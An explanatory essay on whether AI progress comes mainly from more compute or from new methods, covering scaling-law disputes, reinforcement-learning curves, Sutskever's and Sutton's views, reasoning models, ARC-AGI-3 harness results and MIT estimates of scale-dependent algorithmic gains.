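Pearce and Song applied the formula behind Chinchilla to Kaplan's range of model sizes without counting the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that experiments using Kaplan's training schedule, with the output layer left out of the count, also came close to Kaplan's original result.

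Equal scaling has held up fairly well since. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate Hoffmann's third method, and Pearce and Song calculate that the corrected formula gives an exponent of 0.51 instead of 0.46. It is less certain how far the rule extends. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula for the loss, and at the largest current budgets its best ratio of text to model size differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. If one formula is right, following the other on a fixed budget would make the model 10 times too large or too small.

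Chinchilla's rule of thumb for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often deliberately go far beyond it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A small model trained past this optimum costs more to train than a larger one of equal quality, but is cheaper to run.

### How fast training compute has grown

Developers have acted on the compute view by paying for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the doubling time as 5.2 months. The largest run known to Epoch AI is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 900 times Chinchilla's compute budget.

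Sutton expected more computation because its price keeps falling, but that explains only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that growth across AI models in general has been 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of it to higher spending and less to better hardware. Cheaper computation eventually reaches every researcher who waits, but higher spending depends on investors continuing to believe that it will pay off.

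Longer training runs have also contributed. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold.

The supply of chips is growing even more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in a single training run can keep growing faster than that only if the run lasts longer, takes a larger share of the world's chips or uses them more efficiently. Developers could postpone the slowdown by spreading a run over several data centers, but it is still unclear where the compute to sustain the recent rate of progress would come from.

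### Scaling reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned to predict text (pre-training), developers can train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and the training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, asked whether this stage also follows a predictable curve. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem from a set kept out of training, and fitted the formula

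pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model reaches 90% of the possible gain at nine times M. Pre-training loss also has a floor, but current models still improve as they approach it. A reinforcement learning run can come close to its ceiling with a realistic amount of compute.

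Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the curve closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. This gives developers some of the planning ability they already had for pre-training.

But the ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, the researchers' only change was to use 32-bit numbers for the arithmetic in the model's last layer. This reduced small mismatches between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them, and it raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. If the fitted curves are right, no amount of extra compute would have taken the old recipe to 0.61. Other changes, such as the order in which the model sees the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the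 ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues nevertheless present their work as support for Sutton. Some recipes that looked better on a small compute budget did worse on a large one, so researchers should judge a method by how it scales. The team also built its best recipe from existing techniques.

Reinforcement learning has had plenty of room to scale up because it started small. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also cite a more than tenfold increase between o1 and o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Growth like that can't last long, because a 27-fold increase from 3.75% would make reinforcement learning use as much compute as pre-training, and after that it can't grow much faster than total training compute.

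### Whether the lesson takes the ideas for granted

More compute helps only if someone has found a method that can use it. Sutton partly concedes this when he writes that computation helped in speech recognition after "a means was found to put it to good use". In computer vision, researchers first had to invent the convolutional network. AlphaGo likewise needed its neural networks to make use of GPUs.

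Sutton's defenders can answer that he was comparing two kinds of idea, not claiming that progress needs none. He held that ideas that let a system discover things for itself outlast ideas that contain what people have already discovered. He says that the two "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they compete for researchers' time. On this reading, the useful ideas are few and general, and once a field has one, it can improve for years mostly by adding compute.

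Kaplan's finding about the shape of networks supports that reply for variations on the transformer, but it doesn't show that other architectures would have done as well. The correction by Hoffmann and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the reply. It changed only how to divide a compute budget and involved no new learning principle or built-in human knowledge, yet Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute it saved as a gain from better algorithms. The ceilings in reinforcement learning are a similar case, because even with a general method, details of the recipe can decide how much a developer gets out of the compute.

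The Bitter Lesson is good advice about which research to pursue, but it doesn't show that ideas are plentiful. Even if Sutton is right about all his examples, the field could still need a general method that nobody has found yet.

### Whether lower loss means useful abilities

Scaling laws predict loss, but people don't buy models for their loss. Kaplan's exponent of about 0.05 describes the total loss, because his team's formula has no floor below which loss can't fall. Pearce and Song explain that with a floor, the exponent for the reducible part is about 0.18. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about a third, compared with the 11% that an exponent of 0.05 implies. But for a model with Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Ten times the compute would therefore lower the total by less than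 3%.

Any new abilities in a larger model must come with that small change in average loss, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities those will be. The average loss could be the same whether a model gets slightly better at predicting common words or much better at following a rare kind of argument.

Reinforcement learning curves measure success at tasks directly, which avoids part of the problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far such curves carry over to other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics problems, and another on mathematics and some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used nearly twice the compute. The curves predicted the mathematics scores and the average over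 all benchmarks well, but were less reliable for programming and planning.

More training also made the models worse at some things. On several mathematics benchmarks, the trained model solved more problems at the first attempt, but the original solved more when each had 1,024 attempts. Training had made some successful approaches more common and others rarer. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that whether training raises or lowers this share depends on the training data, the benchmark and the original model.

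A defender of the compute view can argue that overall progress is what matters, and that averages are more predictable than single tests. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their models' loss fell on the kind of text used in training, it fell in step on other kinds, such as books and Wikipedia articles. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks as well as on loss. These results are a good reason to expect a larger run to produce a generally better model.

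It is a weaker basis for predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability. Cheng's and Khatri's predictions covered two- to threefold increases in compute, which would take roughly five to eight months at the recent rate of growth. Such predictions can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but a five-year forecast at that rate would have to extend the curve about 3,000-fold.

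## The renewed case for new ideas, and the gains of 2024 to 2026

Ilya Sutskever helped build the case for scaling. He co-wrote the papers on GPT-3 and on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel first interviewed him, in *Ilya Sutskever*, when Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI, and Patel titled one chapter "New ideas are overrated". By their second interview, also titled *Ilya Sutskever*, in November 2025, Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and thought AI had more companies than ideas.

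### Research, scaling and research again

Sutskever divides the recent history of AI into roughly dated periods. The first, from 2012 to 2020, was a period of research, in which people tried many things and followed up whatever looked interesting. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed that adding data and compute to one recipe would reliably give better models, and from 2020 to 2025 nearly everyone scaled it up. Companies liked this because their spending was fairly sure to bring some improvement, whereas research might produce nothing. He thinks a second period of research is now beginning, this time with very large computers.

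He gives two reasons. Pre-training needs data, and the supply is finite. Computers have also become so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform AI, although he is sure it would make a difference. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take just under three years.

His doubt is consistent with the scaling laws. With the exponent of 0.18 that Pearce and Song give for the reducible loss, a hundred times the compute would cut that loss by a little more than half, but the formula doesn't predict which abilities the lower loss would bring. His doubt is the judgment of an experienced researcher, and he offers no measurement to support it.

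He also argues that researchers no longer need the biggest machines to find out whether an idea works. In the 1990s, he says, compute was the bottleneck because people had good ideas but could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. Later, AlexNet needed only two GPUs. The most that any experiment in the original transformer paper used was 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. He accepts that building the best system takes far more compute, and that compute largely determines which company wins when they all use the same method.

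Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a lab with 50 promising ideas would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever replied that SSI, which had raised $3 billion, had more compute for research than its size suggested, because larger companies use much of theirs to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed to public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

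AlexNet and the transformer are also successes picked in hindsight. They show that a good idea can be shown to work on a small machine, but not how many bad ideas looked equally good on one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute on experiments, which would be odd if testing ideas took little compute.

SSI has since sought much more compute. In July 2026 it got access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin hardware, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* reports that Nvidia also invested in the company, and that the two firms said the money would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within a year. This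 is compatible with Sutskever's argument if SSI already has a method and now wants to build a product with it, but it would count against his argument if SSI needs the machines to find out whether its ideas work.

### Why people learn from less data

Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". What they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. For example, a model that scores very well on difficult tests might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when the user points out the second.

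Sutskever compares these models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another practices for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Developers choose the problems they use for reinforcement learning, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration from the tests they want the model to do well on. A model trained that way would resemble the first student.

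People may have an unfair advantage here, because evolution has prepared them to learn certain things. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. He recalls the AI researcher Yann LeCun's point that young people learn to drive after about ten hours of practice, but notes that even a five-year-old can recognize cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably too, so he concludes that people probably have a better general way of learning. The argument is plausible, but abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as spatial reasoning, might also help with mathematics.

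Sutskever says he has opinions about the principle behind human learning but can't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't assess them. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He thinks current methods will keep improving for a while and then peter out.

Matsuda inferred from the anatomy of the cortex that an algorithm was missing, at a time when no machine could hold a general conversation. Sutskever's argument starts from a weakness in machines that can. Both take the brain as proof that a better method exists, and Sutskever's argument has become more like Matsuda's. The Insider quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI's work focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions.

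However, he is less confident than Matsuda about hardware. He acknowledges that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which might make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

### World models and continual learning

LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, goes further than Sutskever. He has long argued that systems trained mainly on text don't learn how the physical world behaves, and that they should instead learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of actions. His argument doesn't depend on the neocortex running a single algorithm. In September 2026 he still rejected language models as a path to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Since video contains far more data than text, his approach offers no obvious saving in compute.

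Sutton's objections are more awkward for people who favor scaling, because many such people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton grants that these models use massive computation. But they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge as text, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he would regard as another instance of the lesson.

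Sutton also thinks language models lack a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs against what happens. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, but that training includes no feedback on whether saying it would be wise. Patel answered that developers can add reinforcement learning afterwards, and that a model trained this way had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because a system can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas in the physical world it has to learn them by acting.

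In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed presented their new company, Oak Lab, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but puts them at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though this is his impression rather than a measurement. He also confirms that his lesson leaves room for sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation.

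Synthetic training data can extend the supply of text, but Sutton calls it a big mistake. Javed explains that experts still have to decide which generated data is good. Their deeper reason is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any system in it that no training set or simulation can cover everything the system will encounter. The system therefore has to keep learning while it works, which is called continual learning.

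Today's models mostly stop changing their weights (their parameters) once users have access to them. Javed calls this an "algorithmic gap". If a developer updates a whole model on one new example, the change can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes two remedies:

1. Give each weight its own learning speed and let the system learn these speeds. Most weights then barely move when a new example arrives.
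2. Keep adding units with random weights during training. In an ordinary network, all the randomness comes at the start and training gradually uses it up.

Some companies already have a partial substitute. Javed mentions Cursor, a programming tool whose developers collect data from many users and update its autocomplete model in batches. This teaches the model what many users have in common, but individual users can't teach their own copy something specific.

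Oak Lab is closer to Matsuda's plan than SSI is. It is working in steps toward a single general design, and Javed wants to keep the team to a few handfuls of people at first. Its target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. But its founders don't think the hardware is ready. Javed says that just storing a trillion parameters would probably take more than 20 watts today.

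Sutton counts on more efficient chips to make up much of the difference. If their efficiency doubles every 18 months, they will be about a hundred times more efficient in ten years (2^(120/18)). The plan would then work if the right algorithm could run on 2,000 watts now. Javed thinks they can do better than that, and Sutton hopes to have the improved continual learning methods within a couple of years.

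SSI may be pursuing something similar. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation in August 2026 that SSI had a model whose weights change while it reads a document. The evidence was thin, consisting of an investor's remark about an imminent launch and a researcher's post about a model from a company he didn't name. Sutskever had not commented.

### Reasoning models

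None of these proposals has yet produced a system that people outside the companies can compare with the leading models. But recent progress offers evidence on the broader claim that new methods still matter. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first "reasoning model", which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many written steps before answering.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement. The analysts fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to compare o1 with GPT-4o, the model from which OpenAI probably built o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pre-training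 compute.

Other tests and pairs of models gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer, at least on these tests. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the models it was applied to. By this measure, it was one of the most valuable ideas in language modeling.

But part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and the longer thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each accounts for a factor of about 3. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 is just Claude 3.5 with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Extended thinking made the model's output 10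 to 20 times longer, so users pay for that share of the gain with every answer.

A reader of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* questions whether measurements of algorithmic progress should treat reasoning training as a complication, since nobody analyzing earlier models would discount those that used the transformer. That seems right for the training method, but the extra computation used for longer answers should still count as compute.

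The gains also varied with the task. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked. Reasoning helped greatly with competition mathematics, where a program can verify the answer, but barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. These differences fit Sutskever's complaint that training on one kind of problem carries over poorly to others, though scores on most benchmarks improved.

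Overall progress sped up around the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards on an index that combines many benchmarks. The change came about five months before o1, so reasoning models can't explain all of it unless the estimated date is slightly off. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, but these concentrate on programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

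People who credit compute can point out that developers then put far more of it into the new method, as the jump from o1 to o3 illustrates. The Decoder summed up this reading in the title of its article on an Epoch AI analysis, *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*. Sutskever has heard that companies now spend more compute on reinforcement learning than on pre-training, but he would rather ask whether there is a more productive way to use it. A model makes a very long attempt at a problem and learns relatively little from it, so the method can use almost any amount of compute.

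Sutskever mentions one candidate, a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows something went wrong before the game ends. A model could learn from a dead end after a thousand steps, before its final answer is graded. He thinks this would save compute without making anything new possible, so it wouldn't fix the generalization problem.

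### A better model with a smaller training run

OpenAI's next two major releases, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, provide a more direct comparison. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as programming and search.

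Epoch AI uses round numbers to illustrate how this could happen. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that followed (post-training). If reasoning methods make pre-training ten times as effective, the company could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. The final run would cost about a ninth as much.

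This doesn't mean pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how well GPT-4.5 should have performed. Meta released eight of these models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so they differed greatly in compute but probably little in method. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as the Llama trend predicted.

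OpenAI had found something with a better return. It may also have been disappointed with the larger model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new training to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for the necessary experiments, or enough suitable training problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release something soon. Its total spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably used more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

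The comparison therefore supports Sutskever on the value of a new method but counts against him on the resources needed to develop one. Getting the first evidence for reasoning training may have taken few resources, but making it work well on a large model evidently took a lot.

Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training had typically used a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, but by one estimate it could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pre-training after eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5.

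### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to the ability Sutskever finds lacking. It consists of small, turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that it tested about 500 members of the public and that people can solve all the games. The benchmark measures whether a player succeeds and how many actions the player needs.

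When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (This is the figure in the April revision of ARC Prize's paper.) In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day ARC Prize reported 99.9% for Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran both versions with different amounts of reasoning:

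| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took less than six months. At fivefold growth a year, the compute of the largest training runs would only have about doubled in that time. The usual growth in compute is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but compute could still have played a large role. A single developer can increase its compute by much more than the average, and a score can climb steeply once a model gets good enough to link several steps together. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games after seeing the public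 ones.

The two models also come from different companies, so they differ in much more than their training budgets. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer comparison. It scored 7.8% on the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The improvement over Sol could still come from more compute, better training methods or both. The Japanese version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large-scale work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which doesn't help to separate the effect of compute from that of training methods.

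The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is easier to interpret because the model is the same in both columns of the table, so neither a larger training run nor a different training method can explain it. On the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the information it selects for its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit.

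Astra also did not need more computation during the test. It did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, and the run cost slightly less. On the combinations of game and effort level that it solved both with the adapter and with the standard harness, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, a figure ARC Prize calculated from both public and semi-private games. Good memory management evidently saved Astra from working out the same things repeatedly.

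The adapter may have removed an obstacle that prevented Astra from using abilities it already had, so the gain does not show that the software supplied the intelligence. A weaker model might gain much less from it. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%. Attributing the whole rise from 0.50% to 99.9% to better training also ignores the change in harness.

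With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and about half as many on average. In these games, at least, it worked out unfamiliar rules from less experience than most people needed, although Sutskever had said ten months earlier that models generalize far worse than people. Astra did this without changing its weights, which suggests that a fixed model with a good memory can do some of what Sutton wants from continual learning.

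Both men can still defend their positions. ARC Prize itself says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Learning a small game is also different from gradually getting better at a job over years.

Astra needed few actions but a lot of computation. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses costs about 0.067 cents per game, while each of Astra's runs through the test cost more than $17,000. The second figure is a price charged to customers, not the cost of electricity alone, and it covers many games, but the difference is still enormous. If computation can make up for less efficient learning, developers may be able to match people on more tasks without finding the principle Sutskever is looking for, though the expense would give them a strong reason to keep looking for it.

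## The case that the two routes cannot be separated

Sutton and Sutskever disagree about what AI needs next, but both treat methods and computation as separate. Other researchers think that the most important methods have their full effect only in large training runs. If so, measuring how much algorithms contributed to past progress requires choosing a scale and a point of comparison first.

The main evidence comes from Gundlach and colleagues at MIT. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The MIT team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

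### Small gains from well-known inventions

They started with a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and swapped its modern components for older ones, one at a time, a method called ablation. For each version, they measured how much compute it took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the versions could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
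| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, which sets how units respond to their inputs | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Simplified rescaling | Standard rescaling | 1.09× |
| Current learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

None of these reaches a factor of 2. The team also found that papers proposing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that compare it with alternatives.

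The gains also do not multiply together, although the usual accounting assumes they do. When the researchers reversed four of the changes at once, to approximate the original transformer of 2017, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted efficiency loss of 3.55×, but the actual loss was 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

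The same thing happened when they compared their modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer uses attention to access all the earlier tokens directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7× advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9×.

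They then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested. These were about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gap that widens with scale

The advantage of 7.9× holds at a loss of 5.3. At a stricter threshold it was 29×. To find out how it changes, the team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text, and fitted a scaling law to each:

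LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

2017-style transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. To see what that is worth, take a transformer trained with compute C and ask how much an LSTM would need to match it. Setting the two losses equal and dividing by C gives

gain ≈ 7.7 × 10^(−5) × C^0.328

This is about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 62 at 10^18. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size of run that the team takes to represent the frontier in 2023, it is about 1,400. (Starting from an LSTM trained with that much compute, and asking how little a transformer would need to match it, gives only about 230.)

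Gundlach and colleagues get 1,309× from their unrounded fits, which they split into two factors. They attribute 352× to the switch from LSTMs to transformers with the proportions Kaplan's team recommended, and the remaining 3.7× to Hoffmann's correction of those proportions.

They calculated the second figure without training any models, by assuming that Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct and working out how much extra compute Kaplan's advice would require. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that advice leads to a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, whereas the best split by Hoffmann's formula is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Near 10^19 FLOP the two recommendations almost coincide, so the correction makes almost no difference. At Chinchilla's own budget, it is worth about a 14× increase in compute. This may be why nobody noticed the mistake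 until training runs had become very large.

The other changes in the reconstruction contribute 2.6×, mostly from mixture-of-experts models, bringing the total to about 3,360×. Because gains multiply, the team calculates each share on a log scale, where the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the fitted exponents could explain the difference.

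The totals have fallen considerably between versions. The first version, from November 2025, gave more than 20,000× by extrapolating to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues give 6,930× in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, while the text of the current version gives 3,360×. Part of the drop comes from stopping at a smaller training run, but extending the current fits to 2 × 10^23 FLOP still gives only about 8,000×.

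### Steady progress from a single switch

A gain that grows with scale can look like a stream of new inventions. Suppose a developer switches from LSTMs to transformers with a run of 10^18 FLOP, and from then on changes nothing except the compute, which grows fivefold a year. The formula above gives:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over the first year's transformer method |
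|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 62× | 1× |
| 1 | 5.0 × 10^18 | 106× | 1× |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 180× | 1× |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 305× | 1× |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10^20 | 517× | 1× |

Algorithms appear to improve by 70% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against the transformer. The developer's programmers would agree that there was no improvement. Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary transformers.

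Dividing past progress between compute and algorithms is similarly difficult. If the field moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^18, an LSTM would need about 62,500 times its original compute to match the transformer's performance. If the method changes first, it contributes 6.5× and the extra compute about 9,600×. If compute increases first, it contributes 1,000× and the method 62.5×. The total is the same in both cases, and no experiment could show which split is correct.

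We can still estimate how far algorithms would have come if training runs had stopped growing. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from Forethought, a research organization that studies the consequences of advanced AI, does this using the first version's numbers. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. The current fits give about 160-fold, so the revisions have changed this result less than the overall total. Most of this gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

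Whether scale dependence explains the original estimate of 22,000× is less clear. One reader of an essay by Steven Byrnes (discussed below) pointed out that the underlying data include models of different sizes from the same years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, a statistical analysis should in principle show this. In practice, compute rose so closely with time that their effects are hard to tell apart. The estimate's first author, Anson Ho, largely accepts the criticism, writing in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that such statistical models tend to assume there is no scale dependence.

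### Whether large runs are needed to find good methods

If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers with small machines may also fail to recognize it. Jack Sanderson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab made this argument in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), several months before the MIT study. They sorted past advances into compute-independent ones, which help both small and large models, and compute-dependent ones, which bring little benefit or even do harm at small scale and become valuable only with a lot of compute.

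The team looked at successive models in the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, then tested some of the techniques on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent techniques, layer normalization (a form of the rescaling described above), rotary encoding and FlashAttention, together gave a gain of about 3.5×. The compute-dependent techniques, which all modified the attention mechanism, did nothing or made the model slightly worse. The researchers don't know why some advances depend on compute and others don't.

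Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention uses, is an example of an algorithmic advance whose value depends on compute. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and mostly tried it on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important as models grew. In his summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) estimates that multi-query attention did not improve training efficiency (a 1× gain), while the transformer improved it by 10× to 50× at large scale. He estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total effect of algorithms.

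That estimate depends on classifying the transformer as compute-dependent, which the MIT measurements contradict. At 10^15 FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in seconds, the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM. By the XLab team's definition, a method that helps at small scale and helps more at large scale is compute-independent. In both studies, the transformer helps large runs the most. But the MIT results suggest that researchers could have recognized its value with very little compute, much as Sutskever says.

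The XLab experiments used a single, small model size. They can show that a technique fails to help a small model, but the team relied on the literature for evidence that it helps a large one. FlashAttention also fits the list poorly because it saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so it provides no gain by the measure Gundlach's team uses.

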